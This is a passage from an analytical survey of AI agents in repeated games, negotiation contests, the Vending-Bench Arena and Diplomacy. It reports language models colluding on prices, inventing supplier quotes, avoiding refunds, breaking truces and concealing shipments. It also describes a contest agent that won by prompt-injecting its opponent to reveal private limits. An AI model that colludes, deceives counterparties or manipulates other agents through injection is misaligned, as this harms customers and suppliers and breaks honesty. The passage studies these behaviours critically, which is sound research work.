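A program does best to stick when an opponent is ready to follow it, and to follow when an opponent sticks and has no other follower. In the last row, the two opponents would naturally pair with each other, so the program does best to stick and compete for the follower. It gets 9 when the follower chooses it and 6 when the follower chooses the other player, for an average of 7.5. EA2 switched between sticking and following depending on its opponents, and could match the best figure in every row.

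If all three sellers chose at random, two of them would stand opposite each other in 22.9% of rounds. This happened in 67.6% of rounds in the first contest and 96.7% in the second. The rankings stayed the same when Zinkevich and colleagues counted only the rounds with such a pair, so finding a partner largely decided the contest.

A pair can do more damage by "sandwiching" the third seller. If the two stand at 1 and 3 o'clock while the third stands at 2, they get 11 each and leave the third with 2. But the third seller can escape by moving the next day. The programs almost always settled for the more stable alliance. A seller scored below 6 in only 14.8% of rounds in the first contest and 1.6% in the second, compared with the 41.7% expected from random play.

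Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues (2012), in *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games*, call such an alliance tacit collusion. They reran the first contest without one slow program and with a new entry of their own, which won. EA2 came second, averaging 8.46 per round, where an equal share would be 8. A program that moved at random came last with 6.96. The other programs could not coordinate with it, so it was usually the one left out, even though it had no weakness for them to discover.

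These alliances are better evidence of coordination during play than Southampton's victory, because the partners had no prearranged code for identifying each other. Rival sellers could keep prices high in a similar way without discussing them. But the human entrants knew that finding a partner would help and wrote their programs to look for one. They had also seen the first contest's results before the second, which may explain part of the rise to 96.7%.

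*Winning, and losing, the Lemonade Stand Game* describes how the team's method succeeded early but failed in the third and fourth contests, which used harder, more general versions of the game. Chapman concludes that how accurately a program predicts its opponents matters more than how realistically it models them.

### Language models in the prisoner's dilemma

Language models play these games without a strategy written for them. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments that mixed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with classical programs such as tit-for-tat and Grim Trigger. Before each move, they prompted the model with the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after that round, and the history of play against that opponent. They told it to maximize its total score and explain its reasoning before choosing. The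 models made 31,949 decisions in all.

Six of the tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classical programs and two language models. Over five phases, every player played every other, and strategies that scored well then gained copies at the expense of those that scored badly. The seventh tournament had three language models, one classical program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy, and a random player. The table shows how often the language models cooperated. The "older" models are GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the "newer" ones are GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

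| Tournament | Chance of ending after each round | Gemini | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% |
| Older models | 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% |
| Newer models | 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| Newer models | 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| Newer models | 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |
| Newer models, random player put back each phase | 10% | 84.4% | 87.3% |
| Newer models with Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% |

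An ending chance of 10% or 25% corresponds to a δ of 0.9 or 0.75, high enough to sustain cooperation against both Grim Trigger and tit-for-tat. At 75%, δ is only 0.25, and defection scores higher. Gemini shifted toward defection and grew from two copies to 16 of the 24 players. The other eight were copies of a version of tit-for-tat that defects first. GPT-4o-mini kept cooperating and had no copies left by the third phase.

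Gemini was also more punitive than GPT-4o-mini in the longer matches. When a match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated only 3.4% of the time right after an opponent had exploited it, compared with 15.5% for GPT-4o-mini. At 25%, the figures were 1.7% and 18.5%. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving in the one tournament it entered, cooperating 62.6% of the time after being exploited, compared with 47.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 9.1% for Gemini.

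Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Gemini as "strategically ruthless", but the prompt told it to maximize its score, and defecting does that in a match that will probably end after one round. The result is good evidence that Gemini could adjust to the length of the game, and weaker evidence that it would betray a partner without such an instruction. GPT-4o-mini's behavior is harder to interpret, because it may have tended to cooperate despite the instruction or may have misjudged the odds. In one explanation it mentioned the 75% chance that the match would end, then chose to cooperate because "this could foster trust".

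The written explanations offer some evidence that the models' reasoning affected their moves. In one rare case, Gemini cooperated in the 75% tournament after calculating that the match would last four rounds on average. The correct figure is 1.33, but cooperation would have been sensible if four rounds were expected. However, Payne and Alloui-Cros did not alter the explanations to see whether the moves would change, so most of their evidence is correlational.

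Payne and Alloui-Cros's claim that the models were "highly competitive" seems too strong. In the six tournaments with twelve strategies, the language models ranked between fourth and ninth by average score. Survival was also a fairly easy test. A strategy with two copies had to score about 13% below the average of all strategies to lose one, and about 12% above it to gain a third, before a final adjustment to keep the population constant. That helps explain why no strategy gained or lost a copy when the newer models played with a 25% chance of ending. Each tournament was also run only once, and by late 2026 all five models were old.

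*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, a 2025 study that tested language models against 240 classical strategies, reports more favorable results, with the models performing as well as the best-known classical programs and sometimes better. Matches either lasted 50 rounds, which both players knew, or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, for an average of 20 rounds. The researchers repeated every pairing 20 times, so their results should be less subject to luck than those of Payne and Alloui-Cros.

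The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because they used different sets of competitors, match lengths and measures of success. The larger study emphasizes how many wins the models had, a measure on which tit-for-tat would score zero. A model can win often by defecting at the right moments and still earn fewer points than a steady cooperator.

The study's comparison with people is less reliable. Ten people and the best model faced an opponent that changed strategy mid-match. According to the results table, the model adjusted in 3.7 rounds and the people in 5.4, but the introduction states that the models were slower. People also showed more long-term cooperation than the model according to the text, but less according to the table. Some of the payoffs look impossible too. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the model reportedly cooperated 81.4% of the time and earned 4.25. If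 that is points per round, the most it could have earned is 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5, or about 3.37.

Both studies told the models that they were playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game that appears in countless books and articles. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, avoided the words "cooperate" and "defect" and called the choices "action a" and "action b". They put six copies of one model into two teams of three and compared three arrangements:

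- every agent played every other for its own score, with no teams
- agents played only members of the other team, for the team's score
- agents played everyone, for both their own score and the team's.

Two of the three small models Tonini and Galke tested, Qwen3 and Phi-4, cooperated most in the third arrangement, even on the first move against an unidentified opponent. They conclude that the combination of rivalry between groups and repeated play increases cooperation. But there could be a simpler explanation. In the third arrangement, six of the 15 matches were between teammates, and the agents had been prompted to value their team's score, so a teammate's points were partly their own. The second arrangement had no matches between teammates.

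### Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

An agent that cooperates well with copies of itself, or with programs it has practiced against, may fail to cooperate with unfamiliar ones. The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, tested cooperation with unfamiliar partners in new situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent used the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Entrants supplied the surrounding code, which could manage the agent's memory, organize its observations and do calculations.

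The agents acted in five kinds of story, described in ordinary language.

- Friends chose which pub to visit.
- Fruit sellers haggled over prices.
- Workers decided whether to join a strike.
- Two villages negotiated a defense against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show played small games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

A program called the Game Master, which also used a language model, determined the result of each action. Teams could practice on public scenarios, but the organizers judged the agents on 14 others with different settings and characters.

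Each scenario ran in one of two modes. In resident mode, most of the players were copies of the submitted agent, and the rest were characters written by the organizers. In visitor mode, a single copy of the agent joined a group of mostly organizer-written characters. A secret signal like Southampton's might help an agent in resident mode but would be useless to a lone visitor. The contest rules also disqualified multiple entries from one participant and entries that overlapped significantly.

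Each agent was scored on its own results in the story. The organizers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding arrangements that also benefited others. They also included some uncooperative characters, so an agent that trusted everyone would lose points. Scores ran from 0, the lowest theoretically possible in a scenario, to 1, the highest.

The average score was 0.426. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline that the organizers called the rational agent. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behavior. Smith and colleagues labeled the scenarios with these skills before the contest began, so they did not choose the labels to fit the results. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade.

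The five highest-rated agents and the baseline then played one another in a final round.

| Agent | Elo in first round | First-round rank | Elo in final | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 4 | 1561 | 1 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 2 | 1538 | 2 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 5 | 1533 | 3 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 3 | 1476 | 4 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 16 | 1459 | 5 |
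| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1 | 1433 | 6 |

The agent that led the first round finished last in the final, below the baseline. Only 26 points separated the top five in the first round, so their order meant little, but the leader had beaten the baseline by 111 points. Its skill at dealing with the organizers' characters evidently did not carry over to five stronger or less familiar partners.

Gemma 2 was small even by 2024 standards and sometimes produced text unrelated to the task, so a stronger model might well have scored higher with the same code. Overfitting may also have lowered the scores. Several participants told the organizers that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios than in the final evaluation.

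## Negotiation contests and simulated markets

In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff table fixes what each player gains from cooperating, while negotiators have to settle that themselves. Both sides gain if they reach a deal, but they compete over its terms, so each has a reason to hide or lie about how little it would accept. In a simulated market, rival sellers can also make deals with each other at their customers' expense.

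### The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition

Researchers have entered bargaining programs in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) every year since 2010. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition started with 7 participants and drew 142 researchers in 42 teams in 2025.

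The agents normally bargain by alternating offers. One makes an opening offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. They take turns until they agree, one of them leaves or the deadline passes. Each agent has a utility function, which scores every possible deal, and a reservation value, which is the score it gets if there is no deal. Each agent knows its own utility function and reservation value but not its opponent's.

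ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) gives the example of Anna and Bart, who are dividing a basket of fruit. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, while Bart likes bananas best and cherries least. Suppose the fruits are worth this much to them, and neither gets anything without a deal:

| | All the cherries | All the apples | All the bananas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | 3 | 1 |
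| Bart | 1 | 3 | 6 |

If Anna and Bart split every fruit equally, each gets 5. If Anna takes the cherries, Bart takes the bananas and they share the apples, each gets 7.5. To find the better deal, they have to learn something about each other's preferences, but an agent that reveals too much is easier to exploit.

The deadline also gives an advantage to whoever makes the last offer, because the other agent can only accept it or fall back on its reservation value. But an agent that demands too much in the last offer may end up without a deal, since it doesn't know what the other would accept. *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024) notes that ANAC agents know the deadline and can plan around it, and that most of them, including winners, follow hand-written rules.

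The scoring rule determines what counts as good bargaining. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) lists an agent's own average utility and social welfare (the sum of both agents' utilities) as measures that ANAC has used. The main league in 2025 combined individual utility with Nash distance, which is how far a deal falls from the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. In the fruit example, sharing the apples gives a product of 7.5 × 7.5 = 56.25. If Anna takes all the apples, she gets 9 and Bart gets 6, for a product of 54. The second deal is better for Anna, but the first scores better on Nash distance. Both deals have a social welfare of 15.

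In that league, one agent negotiated with several others in turn. In one scenario, a job hunter bargained with several employers over salary and office days and was scored only on its best deal. The joint winners, RUFL and SAC Agent, scored 0.714 and 0.733 as the job hunter but only 0.084 and 0.064 as an employer. Bargaining position evidently mattered far more than the small differences in skill between the top agents, so it made sense to score every agent in both roles.

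ANAC's other main league simulates a supply chain, in which agents run factories, buy materials, sell products and try to maximize profit. Three newcomers tied for first in one of its two tracks in 2025. One of them, AlmostEqualAgent, tried to reach agreement quickly by sharing the gains proportionally. It scored 1.0892, while CostAverseAgent, which concentrated on avoiding losses, scored 1.0896, so dividing gains fairly was almost no disadvantage in this market. Aydoğan and colleagues report that the winners of both tracks relied on rules of thumb about the market rather than elaborate models of their opponents. This suggests that a high score may not require much insight into other players, even in a game made up entirely of negotiation.

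### Rewarding agents for misleading each other

For its 2026 main league, ANAC asked entrants to build agents that mislead their opponents. The fruit example shows how this could benefit an agent. If Anna pretends that bananas are her favorite, she can offer them to Bart as a concession and ask for the cherries and apples in return. Bart thinks he is getting the fruit they both want most. With the values above, Anna gets 9 instead of 7.5, and Bart gets 6.

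The league's rules reward the deception itself as well as the better deal. Agent A's score against agent B is

advantage of A + τ(A) / (τ(A) + τ(B))

The advantage is A's gain over its reservation value, divided by the largest gain it could have made. At the end, each agent also submits an estimate of the other's preferences, and the two agents divide one extra point according to the relative accuracy of their estimates. The accuracy of A's estimate, τ(A), is 1 if A ranks all the possible deals in the order B prefers, 0 if A has the order exactly backward, and about 0.5 if A is guessing.

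Suppose A's own estimate scores 0.8. Its share of the extra point then depends on what B believes:

| B's picture of A's preferences | τ(B) | A's share of the extra point |
|---|---|---|
| As accurate as A's picture of B | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated to the truth | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Exactly backward | 0 | 1.00 |

If A reveals nothing, B has to guess, which leaves τ(B) around 0.5. To push τ(B) reliably lower, A must make B believe something false. The formula therefore rewards deception more than secrecy, which few contests do explicitly. A can also gain by reading B more accurately, without misleading it. With τ(B) at 0.5, raising τ(A) from 0.5 to 0.9 increases A's share from 0.50 to 0.64.

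Agents in this league may not store information between negotiations, so an agent that was misled cannot punish the liar in a later negotiation, as tit-for-tat could punish a defector. The rules do guard against a team of agents like Southampton's by requiring entrants to develop each agent independently and barring anyone from co-authoring more than three.

The leaderboard in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, frozen before the official final, covers 25,600 negotiations among 39 submitted agents and the organizers' default agent. ChangAgent led with 5,154 points, AgentNexus_2.0 had 5,092 and the default agent came last with 1,245. These totals combine good deals, accurate estimates and successful disguise, so ChangAgent may not have been the best deceiver. Separate scores for the three would be much more informative, though they would still measure the entrants' skill at writing deceptive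 programs.

### The MIT prompt contest

Vaccaro and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran a contest in which people wrote instructions for copies of GPT-4o-mini instead of writing programs. A later version of their paper reports larger totals than the first, with 278 participants, 451 agents and 180,098 negotiations, including a preliminary round. Walsh writes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that the contest took place in February 2025 and that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has since published the paper.

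Participants practiced with the sale of a used lamp, then competed in a preliminary round over the price of a table. In the final round, the agents negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. Any gain for one side in the chair sale was a loss for the other, but the two contracts covered several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on different ones. Vaccaro and colleagues judged agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the total value they created with the other side, how satisfied the other agent was, and how few turns they took.

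GPT-4.5, a stronger model, also rated each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth and dominance, and a prompt could score high on both. Warm prompts told the agent to be friendly and show understanding of the other side's needs, while dominant prompts told it to be firm and press its own interests.

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. In contract negotiations that ended in agreement, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they talked longer, and longer conversations were more likely to end without one. As a hypothetical example, a warm agent that reached agreement 90% of the time and averaged 50 points per deal would earn 45 points per negotiation, while a tougher agent that reached agreement 70% of the time and averaged 60 points per deal would earn 42.

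These are correlations between the prompts people chose to write and the results they got. Someone who asked for warmth may also have written clearer instructions, so an experiment that added warmth to randomly chosen prompts would be more convincing. GPT-4o-mini may respond to politeness more than other models would. The satisfaction scores also came from AI agents. In a validation study, they had a correlation of 0.576 with people's ratings, so they account for about a third of the variation in those ratings.

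Vaccaro and colleagues compare their result to Axelrod's finding that successful programs were "nice". Axelrod used the term to mean never defecting first, while warmth in the MIT contest describes an agent's manner. A warm agent can still exaggerate its other options or hide its limits. The result therefore shows that courtesy helped agents close deals, but not that honesty did.

The prize for value claimed went to an agent that opened with a prompt injection, a message written so that the model receiving it treats part of the text as an instruction. The injection got the other agent to reveal what it might offer. Whenever that agent later proposed something worse, the winning agent replied "How am I supposed to do that?", a question that the negotiation expert Chris Voss recommends. Taivo Pungas, who works for the negotiation software company Pactum, called the winning agent Inject+Voss.

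In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being 'Most Valuable'*, Pungas suggests that the tactic worked because models that had revealed their preferences tended to stand by them. He also explains that the platform delivered every negotiating message as an ordinary user message, which is how a model normally receives requests from the person it is helping. The harness may therefore have made the agents unusually easy to manipulate. While testing, he found that an agent would often reveal its limits if he said he had lost the paper with its offers and asked for a reminder. This was clearly deception, since there was no paper. The injection is harder to classify, because an agent can obey an instruction it should have ignored without believing anything false.

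Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% on opponent satisfaction, which kept it from ranking high overall. Walsh reports that the overall winner's prompt told the agent to reason step by step about its goals, its limits and the other side's priorities before making an offer, and to keep this reasoning secret. In the contract negotiations, this agent earned the most points, and its opponents gave it the second-highest satisfaction score in the competition.

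Every negotiation was a single encounter, so an agent exploited by Inject+Voss could not refuse to deal with it again. The contest shows that people could get one model to give away private information, but it offers little evidence about what that model would do if nobody gave it a tactic.

Model arenas can test that more directly if someone examines the conversations as well as the deals. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation contest between language models, found differences in how the models deceived, calculated and followed instructions that the deals alone did not reveal. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has published excerpts from agents' conversations in a simulated market.

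### How Vending-Bench Arena works

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market in which models compete, grew out of a test for one model at a time. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine to see whether they could manage a simple business for a long time without losing track. Even models that usually made a profit had runs that collapsed, sometimes because they misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. The current solo version, Vending-Bench 2, adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds.

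1. In the solo game, each model starts with $500 and a vending machine, and pays a daily fee of $2.
2. The model looks for suppliers, negotiates with them by email and orders stock.
3. It fills the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, season and weather.
4. In the Arena, rival models run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money. They know that the others are AI agents, but human pseudonyms conceal which model is which.
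5. After a simulated year, the model with the most money in the bank wins.

*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that a solo run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Runs this long are expensive, and the Arena rounds with published counts had only four to six games each.

According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. Sellers can therefore profit from agreeing on a price, but each has an incentive to undercut the others. Suppose three sellers buy drinks for $1.50 a bottle, agree to charge $2.15 and share 90 customers a day equally. Each sells 30 bottles and makes $19.50 a day. If one drops its price to $2.14 and wins every customer, it makes $57.60 that day and the others make nothing. If the others respond with a price war that wipes out everyone's profit, the seller that broke the agreement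 still has only $57.60 after three days, compared with the $58.50 it would have made by keeping to it.

The sellers are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means colluding. A model can also deceive by inventing a rival quote to get a discount from a supplier, promising a customer a refund it never pays, or agreeing to a price it intends to undercut.

### The rounds of 2026

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 played the Arena in February against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 got all three rivals to agree to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and celebrated when they accepted. It exploited GPT-5.2's shortage when that model ran low on stock. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought exclusively from that company, and got a 40% discount. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*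 adds that Opus 4.6 avoided paying refunds.

The episode shows that a language model could organize a cartel without being told to, and that three models from three developers would join. It doesn't show how often this would happen. Andon Labs later reported the same kinds of behavior in Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, so the behavior was not limited to one model.

Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs wrote about on May 28, behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. It still joined price agreements, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the earlier models' other deceptive or power-seeking conduct. In one case it raised its main drink prices by about 34% after agreeing to collude. It frequently threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price. In the Arena it lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

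Most of the reasons Andon Labs gives for Opus 4.8's lost profits have nothing to do with honesty. The model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, often left its machine mostly empty, and refused to lower its price for Coke when sales stopped. Opus 4.7 also bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and some of that difference could be because Opus 4.8 didn't lie.

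Its successor in the tests, Claude Fable 5, played five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted on June 9, reports that Fable 5 started every price agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, while GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 finished last, although it also lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote and planned to control a competitor's prices by making the competitor dependent on it for supplies.

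Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that wide would still occur by chance about one time in ten, so the result supports Andon Labs' claim that Fable 5 colludes more readily, but not conclusively. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents. After adjusting for this volume, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 still sent emails about coordination at more than twice the rate of Opus 4.8.

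In the July round, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. It told the others that everyone would sell out within days at a profit. They agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

GPT-5.6 Sol deceived the others if it already planned to undercut them when it made the proposal, but if it decided to do so only after they agreed, it broke a promise instead. The speed of the price cut suggests deception, but the prices alone are not enough to establish it.

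Over the whole round of six Arena games, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to Andon Labs' count in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These counts would be more informative with the number of truces each model made, because a model that makes more truces has more chances to break one. Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main United States antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and a division of products among the sellers.

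The latest round, in September, had a different result. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among the three models in four Arena games. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games. All three models deceived suppliers, however. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments.

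Four games without a cartel are weak evidence that these models don't form them. Models that colluded in half of all such games would still go four games without colluding about 6% of the time. There is stronger evidence that the models share a tendency to deceive suppliers, because all three did it and each came from a different developer. Anyone testing only for price-fixing would have found no misconduct in this round.

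### Solo balances and Arena balances

Some press reports on the July round got the winner wrong. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes the competition among the three models and then reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That figure comes from the solo game. The leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists Opus 5 at $11,181.87, averaged over five runs with no competitors.

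TechFeed, summarizing a RuntimeWire article, treats the two games separately. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished first in the Arena with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. But RuntimeWire wrote in its headline that Opus 5 colluded with its rivals to win. The mistake matters because it presents a second-place finish as evidence that treachery works.

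The table compares solo and Arena balances for the two most recent rounds, leaving out Kimi K3.

| Model | Round | Alone | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Every model made less money when it had competitors, as one would expect when customers look for the lowest price. The rankings also changed. Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran alone but finished behind it in the Arena, and Grok 4.7 lost its solo lead over Opus 5.5 in the same way. Neither reversal is reliable, because the Arena gaps are about $400 and $164, while Andon Labs gives a margin of $2,094 on Opus 5's solo average. The July results therefore don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was the better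 competitor, but they also don't support the claim that Opus 5 won by colluding.

### Told to make money in a simulation

The prompt emphasized maximizing profit, and all of these models were scored only on their bank balance. They often realized that the business was not real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip one payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A person who would never fix prices at work might well do so in a business game, and models may likewise behave differently in the Arena than they would in a real business.

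Andon Labs accepts part of this. It acknowledges that a model can excuse its conduct if it believes no real people are affected, and it warns against reading too much into one evaluation. But it also points out that Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. In one run the model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run it considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization". If Fable 5 had regarded the whole exercise as a harmless game, it would have had no reason to refuse fraud or to present collusion as something respectable.

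Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act rather than on how much harm it would do. Another possibility is that the model learned in training to recognize insurance fraud as a crime, while price agreements appear in its training material under many names, some of them respectable. Andon Labs could test the two explanations in a market where collusion is easy to detect, because they imply different behavior there.

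The instructions also can't explain why models in the same game behaved differently. GPT-5.5 had the same goal as Fable 5 and received invitations to collude, but it never accepted one and still earned more. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 in refunds over the six Arena games, while Opus 5 paid $8.54. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a game, or 1.5% of its final balance. A model could therefore pay refunds and still win, so the refund figures are some evidence of propensity, whereas a lie in Clocktower is mostly evidence of capability. Part of the gap may still come from how certain each model was that it was in a simulation, because a model that is more certain has less reason to care about the customers.

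The models' stated reasons for behaving well varied too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, refused to collude, saying that integrity mattered more than short-term profit. When Opus 4.8 refused, it usually seemed worried about punishment. The Arena has a tool for reporting other agents' unfair behavior, and before colluding, Opus 4.8 wondered whether anyone would report it. If these explanations reflect what drives the models, removing the reporting tool should make Opus 4.8 collude more but leave Sonnet 4.5's behavior unchanged. This experiment would be easy to run and would be a better guide to the models' motives than their own explanations.

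In a newer contest, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. Their customers are real, so bad behavior can't be excused on the grounds that it affects no real people. Judging by early tallies, the agents seem to have had little opportunity to exploit anyone so far. For example, one business, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503.

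## Diplomacy: promises that can be checked against moves

When GPT-5.6 Sol undercut the minimum price it had just proposed, researchers could not tell from the prices whether it had lied or changed its mind. The same question comes up many times in a game of the board game Diplomacy, but the record is better. Every turn, players promise each other particular moves and then write down the moves they make, so researchers can compare the two.

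### The rules and an example

Seven players control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey on a map of Europe in 1901. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives the full rules. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers, and each center lets its owner keep one army or fleet. A player who captures 18 centers wins outright. More often the game ends by agreement or at a fixed date, and players with more centers score higher.

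A turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players. All seven then submit their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring region or support another unit, including another player's. A fleet can also carry an army across the sea. Each unit has a strength of 1, and each supporting unit adds 1. The stronger side takes the region, and a tie leaves everyone in place. A lone unit can't dislodge another, so players who want to advance usually need a neighbor's help, and the rules don't make the neighbor keep its word.

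In an example from Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, England has a fleet in Norway and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the strait to the south. England offers to support the German fleet into Sweden, and Germany agrees. Here are four ways the turn could end:

| Germany's plan when it agreed | Germany's final order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move to Sweden | Move to Sweden | Promise kept |
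| Attack Norway | Attack Norway | Lie |
| Move to Sweden | Move to Denmark, after noticing a threat from France | Change of mind |
| Move to Sweden | An invalid order, so the fleet stays put | Mistake |

Germany breaks its promise in the last three cases, and England wastes its support each time. Only the lie clearly meets the definition of deception used here. The change of mind is borderline if Germany could have warned England but chose not to. Wongkamjan and colleagues count it as deception because it leaves England with a false belief. Germany's final order shows that it broke its promise, but telling the three cases apart requires knowing Germany's plan.

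### Programs that signed contracts

For decades, Diplomacy programs either negotiated in DAIDE, a formal language with fixed terms for alliances and moves, or played a version of the game without communication. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, gave non-communicating programs a way to sign contracts about the next turn, such as an agreement not to attack each other. Programs that broke contracts whenever it seemed profitable won two to three times as often as programs that always complied. The researchers then introduced programs that punished a violator for the rest of the game, giving as much weight to lowering its chances of winning as to raising their own. When most players punished violations, the violators won less often than the punishers.

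Kramár and colleagues also tuned a violator to choose the best moment to break a contract against six punishers. It kept 99.8% of its contracts and won only 1.7% more often than the punishers. In the games where it broke one, it waited until turn 82 of about 101, on average. Its good record came from the threat of punishment, so a low rate of broken promises does not by itself show that an agent tends to be honest.

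### How Cicero tied its messages to its moves

In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, introduced Cicero, a program from Meta that negotiated with people in ordinary English. It combined a planning program with a language model trained on nearly 13 million messages from human games. It worked as follows:

1. The planner predicted every other player's move from the board and the conversations so far.
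2. It chose a move for Cicero that did well against those predictions, with a slight preference for moves that matched what Cicero had said.
3. It chose a move for the player Cicero was about to write to. This had to be a move the player might plausibly make, and the planner picked the one that helped Cicero most.
4. The language model wrote a message that fit both moves, which Bakhtin and colleagues call the intent.
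5. Filters rejected messages that made no sense, contradicted the intent or would weaken Cicero's position.

The planner ran again whenever Cicero sent or received a message, and Cicero played the latest plan at the end of the turn. Since the intent contained the move Cicero planned to make, its messages about the current turn should usually have been honest when it sent them. Experts checked unfiltered messages from 126 positions and judged 93% consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a language model that had neither the intent nor a description of the board.

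The design still left room for misleading messages. Cicero could change its plan after making a promise without telling the other player. The planner chose only the current turn's move, and a model that imitated people supplied the moves for later turns, so a promise about next year was not tied to anything Cicero had planned. One filter also guarded against giving too much away. When eight candidate messages differed enough in how they affected Cicero's prospects, the filter rejected the worst three. Brown and colleagues compare this to not announcing that you will play rock in rock, paper, scissors. A message warning a player of an attack would often be among those rejected.

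Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for negotiation each turn. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. An equal share would be 14.3%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The researchers did not tell the players during these games that one opponent was a program, partly because some people in an earlier experiment had tried to identify the program to attack it.

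### Was Cicero honest?

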